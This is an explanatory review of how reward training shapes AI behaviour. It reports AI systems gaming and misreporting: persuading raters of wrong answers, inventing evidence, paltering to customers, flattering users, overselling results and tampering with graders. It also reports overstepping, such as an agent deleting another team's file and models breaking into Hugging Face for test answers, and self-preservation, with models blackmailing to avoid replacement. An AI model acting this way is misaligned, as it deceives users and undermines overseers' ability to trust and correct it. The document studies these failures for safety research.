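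Raters still put in the effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers used the same training method but rewarded the models only for being correct, the models became more accurate and raters' approval of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

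Raters' comments and the models' answers show how the persuasion worked. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the few tests raters tried. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made its mistake easy to find.

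The time limit probably contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, and raters had three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so the questions were not beyond human ability. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. It was a fixed rule rather than one learned from human ratings, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did, but it trained the model to pass a superficial check.

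### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem that they found in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the reward models scored answers about a passage without receiving the passage. The policy received only the passage's opening, which in 86–88% of examples was too little to determine the answer. The policy therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished correct answers anyway, so the main way left to earn a higher score was to sound correct.

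When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model so that both the policy and the reward model could be given the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the difference came from the missing text.

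Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has yet tested how much this mattered. According to Chandna's team, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either.

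The finding that raters approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The experiments are good evidence for the narrower claim that training on approval teaches persuasion when neither the policy nor the grader can determine which answer is right. This could happen on tasks too difficult for raters to check, but the jump to 72% shows that it is much less likely when the grader can check the answer.

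### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

A shopper relying on a chatbot also lacks information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated an online shop in which the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could see at most its price. They trained two small Llama models on the ratings customers gave at the end of each conversation. Customers became more satisfied during training, but their purchases met their needs less often. Another language model played the customers during training, so this part of the work shows what happens when a chatbot is trained to satisfy customers immediately, but is weaker evidence about how real people rate.

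In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what these chatbots had learned to say, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Before training, one model claimed that the product had a feature the customer wanted in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information about that feature. After training, it did so in 84.5% of them. In cases where its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

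Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of their answers as a measure of their beliefs. After training, a model's claims to customers depended much less on these beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts, not more confused about them. The probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, but ignorance can't explain why a model denied in one setting that a product had a feature and claimed in another that it did.

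The most damaging tactic was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. On a scale where a purchase is worth at most 1 to the customer and a useless one counts as −1, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Paltering is also hard for raters to penalise. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify various kinds of bullshit, their agreement was barely better than chance.

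### Users who rate advice about themselves

Users asking for advice often have a personal stake in the answer, which paid raters usually lack. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy for not studying how people perceive it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this and also measure how sycophantic advice affects people's judgment.

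The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who had used the other version. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, and telling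 participants that a human had written the reply made no significant difference.

Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher in both experiments covered by an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A developer who trained on those ratings would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

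In the imagined disputes, outside observers had judged the person to be at fault, so the supportive reply moved people away from that judgment. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, which may differ from what they later did.

These results apply most directly to developers who train on users' own ratings. Chandna and colleagues stress that users' feedback differs from that of paid raters, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' feedback.

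### Whether better rating would repair the score

Developers could respond by choosing raters more carefully and paying them to be accurate. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of the 45 readers they had hired, mainly for low accuracy, and paid the rest twice as much for a correct judgment as for an incorrect one. The remaining raters were still misled. The researchers didn't show the same answers to people with unlimited time, so it is unknown how much a longer time limit would help. Extra time should help when the evidence is in front of the rater, as in the reading task, but it can't help a shopper who has no way to see a product's features.

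Panels help only if their members are right more often than wrong. If five raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. But after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, Wen's raters were right only 41.5% of the time. If that figure applied equally to every question, a majority of five would be right 34% of the time.

AI assistance has had mixed results. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They also note that few studies test AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most. They tested one automatic aid themselves, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had almost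 perfectly identified faulty code from a model trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on the programs from their trained model.

Showing raters the consequences of an answer has worked better, at least in the simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning whether the product met their needs, then had 200 real people shop with one of the two chatbots.

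| Chatbot trained on | Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, but slightly higher for the one that had led them to much worse purchases. A developer who compared the chatbots on those ratings alone would have slightly preferred that one.

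The method can work even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. A rater who has to guess how a purchase will turn out can be swayed by the chatbot's promises, but the simulated outcome doesn't depend on them, so exaggerating doesn't raise the chatbot's score. The method is easiest to apply when the outcome is quick and clear, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer asked for. It is harder to apply to advice about a quarrel, because the consequences may take months to appear and a simulation would have to predict how both people will behave.

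## Case reports from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward led to unintended behaviour in ChatGPT. These accounts concern full-scale training and real users, which experiments can only imitate. But OpenAI was investigating its own product, and it did not report, for either case, retraining the model without the suspected reward to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

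### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

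OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users, like paid raters, sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

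A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change, because training follows the weighted total. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job with no savings. The primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer's total is 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 higher, and training starts to favor it.

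The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

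OpenAI's standard tests before the release showed no cause for concern, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user reactions and later called that "the wrong call".

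The A/B test was a poor check on this update, which had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good, as Liang and colleagues found with customers' immediate ratings. The expert testers applied a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

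OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and have volunteers try some models before release. It would also treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results were good. These measures mainly change how the company checks a finished model. For training, OpenAI planned to refine its methods to steer models away from sycophancy and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy when people come to regret following bad advice. It will help less when they never learn the advice was bad, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

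Going back to the old version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy. OpenAI removed all the changes together, so the rollback can't show which part was responsible. The thumbs-up data is a plausible cause, particularly given the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users for approval. But to establish this, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models.

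### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the investigation to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and at first nobody was very alarmed.

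The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, such as "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in a response without that personality.

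Those figures alone don't show that the reward was responsible. The prompt asked for playful language, which might have led a model to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded them. OpenAI therefore examined the training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

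OpenAI didn't say how large the advantage was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured their general style more than the words themselves. This makes little difference to training, because reinforcing a high-scoring answer reinforces the goblins along with the rest of it.

Goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if goblins went from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000 without it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily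 make it more likely in others.

OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers then spread the habit further, in a loop:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers written under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of those answers contain a distinctive verbal tic, such as "goblin".
3. Training makes the tic more common in the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers select some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
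5. A model that learns to imitate the examples uses the tic still more readily.

By the last step, the reward is no longer needed. If an answer with a goblin enters the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt that produced it, the model simply learns that this is how a good answer sounds. It may then write more such answers, which developers may reuse in turn. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

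OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added a line to the instructions for Codex forbidding talk of these creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's query (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

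The evidence that the reward caused the habit is much stronger here than in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI identified one reward, found that it gave higher scores to answers containing the words on matched tasks, and saw the words become more common as training went on. The drop in mentions of goblins after Nerdy's retirement adds little to this evidence, because retiring the personality also removed a prompt that encouraged playful language. The evidence for how the habit reached GPT-5.5 is weaker. The fine-tuning data contained the words, but OpenAI hasn't reported training a model on the same data without them, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reused answers.

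OpenAI could count mentions of goblins more easily than it could measure sycophancy, which requires knowing what a candid answer would have been. The company didn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, which may have come from a language-model judge rather than human comparisons. The case is therefore better evidence about training on imperfect scores in general than about training on human approval.

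### Public leaderboards as a target

Chatbot Arena uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its visitors' blind votes into public scores for models. These scores measure human approval, and every developer can try to raise them. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now use them to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public came 32nd when the leaderboard's organisers added it. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human preferences. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants, and one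 of its executives denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on benchmark test sets.

The difference in rank suggests that tuning for conversation won votes, but Meta didn't publish how it trained the two versions, so outsiders can't attribute the difference to a particular reward. Voters weren't necessarily mistaken. They may have enjoyed talking to the experimental version more, but their enjoyment is weak evidence of how well it would have served someone who needed correct code.

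Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Developers could keep the results private and publish only the best model's score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study.

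When a developer chooses the best of many scores, part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, so chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

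More votes reduce the margin of error and therefore the benefit of luck. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's organisers at LMArena, puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the luck effect.

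Score gaps can also reflect real differences between variants. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap means the higher-scoring model should win about 55% of votes between the two. LMArena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is good, but "better" here means better at winning votes. A model whose confident tone or attractive formatting appeals to voters will keep its advantage however many people vote, whereas new votes will correct a lucky score.

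Singh and colleagues also tested how much developers could gain by training on the leaderboard's data. They fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, keeping the amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Because the researchers varied the mixture themselves, this is firmer causal evidence than the Llama 4 episode. But the model learned by imitating example answers, not by training on a reward. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

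The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants privately. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It did agree that when a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes.

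### User reports and cheating rates

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which the project Reward Hacking in the Wild collected from GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model labelled the reports by category, and a report can have several labels. The most common is "overeagerness", at 43.4%. Only 328 reports (9.1%) are labelled "sycophancy" and 217 (6.0%) "reward hacking". The project rates 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about four-fifths as negligible or minor.

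The collection is useful for finding examples, but it can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported, and the project describes its 3,607 reports as unverified. Programmers, who use GitHub and Hacker News heavily, probably contributed far more than their share. Sycophancy is also especially likely to go unreported, since someone who enjoys an agreeable answer has no reason to complain. Users also can't see what a model's training rewarded, so even an accurate report of cheating doesn't establish its cause.

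Most documented cheating by agents exploits tests and automatic graders, not people's approval. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives many examples. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and it judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures similar behaviour in 13 models by giving them chances to skip a verification step, infer an answer from stray metadata or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work.

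A test that accepts a faked result is a faulty proxy, but not because a rater was flattered or in a hurry. Such cases therefore bear more on training with verifiable rewards than on RLHF. "Overselling", where an agent tells the user that a task went better than it did, is closer to seeking approval. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found high rates of it. A user who trusts the agent's summary might well give it a thumbs-up. But the study examined finished agents, so it can't show that such ratings taught them to oversell.

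Standardised tests avoid the problem of self-selected reports. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that runs models through the same 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. It lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

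The spread among the models is far too wide to be chance, but small differences near the top mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The 25 scenarios take place in only 11 environments, and the models might rank differently on another set. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

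"Cheating" on the tracker also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately, so a low cheating rate doesn't mean a model gives candid advice. And because the tracker compares finished models that differ in data, size and training, we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's low rates come from better rewards, training tests that are harder to cheat on, or something else.

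## Philosophical arguments that a score cannot convey reasons

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a score can't teach a model why people judge as they do, even if better rewards might have kept the flattery and the goblins out of ChatGPT. People often confuse three separate objections: that a reward turns a rule into something a model can trade off against other rewards, that comparisons record people's preferences but not the values behind them, and that a system trained on text never learns what its words mean. Someone can accept one and reject another. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, for example, has co-written both a criticism of RLHF as a way of teaching values and an argument that RLHF helps give a model's words their meaning.

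### Rules that become prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, imagine an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. The negotiation stalls, and disclosing a confidential message would rescue it. For someone who accepts the rule, rescuing the deal is no reason to disclose. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this kind of rule an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Such a rule can have exceptions. A threat to someone's safety might justify forwarding the message that revealed it, but rescuing the deal would still not count as a reason to forward it.

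Baum and colleagues argue that reward-based training can't teach a rule of this kind. Their argument has seven premises:

1. Alignment training shapes a model only by making policies more likely the more reward they earn, and it rewards only behaviour that it scores.
2. A reward can teach a rule only as a cost for breaking it, and an agent weighs costs against gains. A large enough gain will therefore outbid the rule.
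3. Training charges the cost only when a grader notices the violation. It charges nothing to an agent that always complies, and nothing to one that complies only where it would be caught.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and sometimes an unnoticed violation is the only way to finish.
5. Deployed agents mostly act where nobody scores them, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and can face larger gains than any they met in training.
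6. For some rules, no benefit to the task should justify a violation.
7. Relying on an agent to keep those rules requires evidence of what it does when nobody would notice, and no such evidence is currently available.

The table applies the third and fourth premises to the email agent.

| | Grader would notice | Grader scores the episode but would miss the violation | Nobody scores the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
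| Agent that always complies | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing, and the deal stays stalled | Discloses nothing |
| Agent that complies only where it would be caught | Discloses nothing | Discloses, and closes the deal | Discloses when it pays |
| Effect on training | None | Favours the second agent | None |

Baum and colleagues propose making such violations impossible for the agent, for instance with software that holds any email to an unauthorised recipient until a person approves it.

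Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a large enough reward for closing the deal outweighs the deduction for disclosing. Suppose that β is 1, closing the deal adds 3 points to the score, and a disclosure that the grader notices subtracts 5. Training then multiplies the odds of disclosing, relative to letting the deal stall, by exp(−2), or about 0.14. If closing the deal adds 8 points instead, training multiplies those odds by exp(3), or about 20, even though the grader catches every disclosure. If the grader catches only one disclosure in ten, the average deduction is half a point, and even the 3-point deal multiplies the odds by about 12.

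A developer who sees agents breaking the rule and accepting the penalty can raise the penalty, but only for stakes that come up in training. A separate score for the rule doesn't help much either, unless the rule has absolute priority, which a single number can't express. Baum and colleagues give the example of Safe RLHF, which treats harmlessness as a constraint and enforces it with a penalty that it raises or lowers until the constraint holds on average.

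One objection is that developers also give models written rules to read, which seems to be a second way of teaching them. Baum and colleagues reply that scored behaviour determines how a model acts on what it reads. A model that accepts the rules as binding and one that follows them only when it benefits from doing so will behave alike wherever someone would notice the difference. They exempt training a model to imitate examples, or on documents that explain the norms, from the argument about prices, because such training attaches no penalty to violations.

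### Whether the network weighs the price

The argument about outbidding depends on its second premise, which moves from a fact about the objective to a claim about the agent. The objective does penalise disclosure. But one network might never treat disclosure as an option, while another considers it each time and finds the penalty too high. The two behave identically in every episode where the penalty exceeds the gain, so training on those episodes can't favour either. What each would do for a much larger gain depends on how it generalises. Baum and colleagues accept that "something constraint-like might emerge inside the network", but claim that nothing in the objective selects for it.

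*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that reward can teach something close to a prohibition. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. As Baum and colleagues predict, a policy that gives the two goals fixed weights chooses the task almost every time once the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward that choice. Another policy tallies which action people rewarded in each kind of situation. Where people never reward the task, this policy's probability of choosing it falls towards zero with experience.

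The tally is an idealised learner, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work this way. Later training that rewards only task performance can undo what the tally has learned. And because the tally records what people reward, it doesn't protect against violations they don't notice.

Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that current models treat breaking a rule as a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The models' reasoning included statements that this was unethical, and explicit instructions against it reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. These results are consistent with high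 stakes outweighing a rule, but equally consistent with a model having learned to describe blackmail as wrong without learning to refrain from it in a setting like this.

The argument about detection is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on how the network represents the rule. If an unnoticed disclosure closes the deal, training rewards the disclosure. How much this matters depends on how often such episodes occur in training and whether the agent ever tries disclosing in them, since an update can reinforce only what the model has done. Baum and colleagues leave the size of the effect as an empirical question. They also note that a bias towards simple policies would favour the agent that always complies, because it doesn't have to work out whether anyone would notice.

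Testing can't fully settle which kind of agent a developer has, because an experiment that records what an agent does when it seems to be unobserved is itself a form of observation. The developer learns something if the agent breaks the rule, but compliance counts in the agent's favour only if it couldn't tell that it was being tested. Such tests still have some value, because agents differ in how well they recognise them and researchers can try to change what a model believes about its grader. But good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model is better at spotting tests.

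### The values behind a preference

Values such as honesty and helpfulness are harder to pin down than a confidentiality rule, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are a poor record of them. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that someone considers one option better than another. People usually make that judgement using "thick" concepts, such as honesty, humour or health, which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Calling an answer helpful, for example, involves working out what the asker wanted to achieve and judging whether the answer serves that aim.

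Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value that matters, decides how to trade those values off in this context (if they can be traded off at all), and then chooses. RLHF normally records only the choice.

Losing the reasons matters when the context changes. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) gives the example of having to judge a friend's mediocre novel while being both helpful and honest. A rater might prefer a gentle verdict to a blunt one because the friend writes for pleasure and needs encouragement. If the friend were about to spend their savings on printing the book, the same rater, with the same values, might prefer the blunt verdict. A model could work this out if it had learned why the rater preferred the gentle verdict, but it would get the second case wrong if it had learned only that raters prefer gentle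 verdicts.

A verdict also leaves out the considerations that were outweighed. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a standard philosophical example in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still explains why you feel you should apologise to your friend. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish an overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it, and point out that the usual reward allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect. They also distinguish doing the right thing from responding fittingly. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has done the right thing for a reason unrelated to why it is right, and a score for the donation alone wouldn't reveal this.

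These arguments are strongest for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. Knoks and Slavkovik say an agent trained with RLHF can't justify a decision beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". A language model can at least produce a justification in ordinary moral terms, whether or not that justification reflects how it reached the decision. Its pretraining text describes broken promises and the apologies that follow, so RLHF doesn't have to teach it the connection from scratch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts by imitating human text. If so, human comparisons of responses only have to direct the model to a concept of honesty it already has.

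Raters' comparisons may not settle how to weigh honesty against kindness in kinds of cases nobody rated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know what trade-offs they want. They object to using one for an assistant that serves one person across many parts of life, where there may be no agreed way to trade some values against others.

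Judges face a similar problem when a new case differs from earlier ones. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to judges and stresses that judges give reasons, which guide later decisions. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a US defamation case, the court explained which facts made Gertz a private figure rather than a public one, so later courts could look for the same facts about other people. A preference dataset is more like a law report that lists only who won, because it records which response was preferred but not why.

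Written reasons still require judgment, however. Caputo borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban covers a child's bicycle, and a longer definition still wouldn't settle cases that nobody foresaw. People learn what such a rule means from examples and explanations together, and comparisons can provide some of the examples.

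### Helpful, harmless and honest

Developers often ask raters to judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and honest. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that developers leave these words vague. Anthropic researchers proposed the three criteria partly because they were "simple and memorable", and in a later project, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. Two raters can therefore apply different ideas of harm without anyone noticing.

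The values also conflict. An overly cautious model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Friendly phrases can also work against honesty. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that a chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" implies an emotional life it doesn't have, so making it pleasant to use can mean misleading people about what it is.

One criticism of an Anthropic procedure is that it asks which of two answers is less harmful, when the chosen answer may still be harmful. This is a fair point about the labels, but it doesn't mean the trained model's answers must also be harmful. If raters consistently choose the less dangerous of two answers, the reward model can learn to score a harmless third answer above both.

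Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that aligning AI with human values is impossible by technical means alone. They argue partly that situations vary endlessly, so no dataset can cover every one that matters. No person's upbringing covers them all either, yet people apply their values in situations they were never taught about. The argument therefore works only if models are much worse than people at extending values to new cases, which has to be shown by testing models rather than by reasoning about datasets. They also argue that communities disagree about values and keep renegotiating them. Better generalisation can't settle whose interpretation a model should extend.

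### Situations unlike any that people rated

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more specific worry about new situations when she questioned the writer Brian Christian after a talk at Yale. *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF* gives a transcript. Christian had described the backflip experiment, and Paul pointed out that the people comparing the clips already knew what a backflip was. She was concerned about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, the arrival of the internet or a president who doesn't follow the rule of law. People predict and describe such events badly before they happen, and afterward their earlier judgments about what is better than what may no longer be valid.

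Christian replied that models can express calibrated uncertainty. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that fits none of the categories. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 40% chance has the first kind of uncertainty. Someone asked to rate advice about online privacy in 1980 would have struggled to understand the question.

One reader objected that developers could use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is confused. The transcript's author replied that the model would also have to be confused at the right times. That is harder, because nothing prompts a model to ask when it mistakes a new event for a familiar one. Another reader raised cases where people's existing preferences leave several futures equally acceptable, and choosing one is part of deciding what to value. Asking questions wouldn't uncover the right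 answer in these cases, because there isn't one yet.

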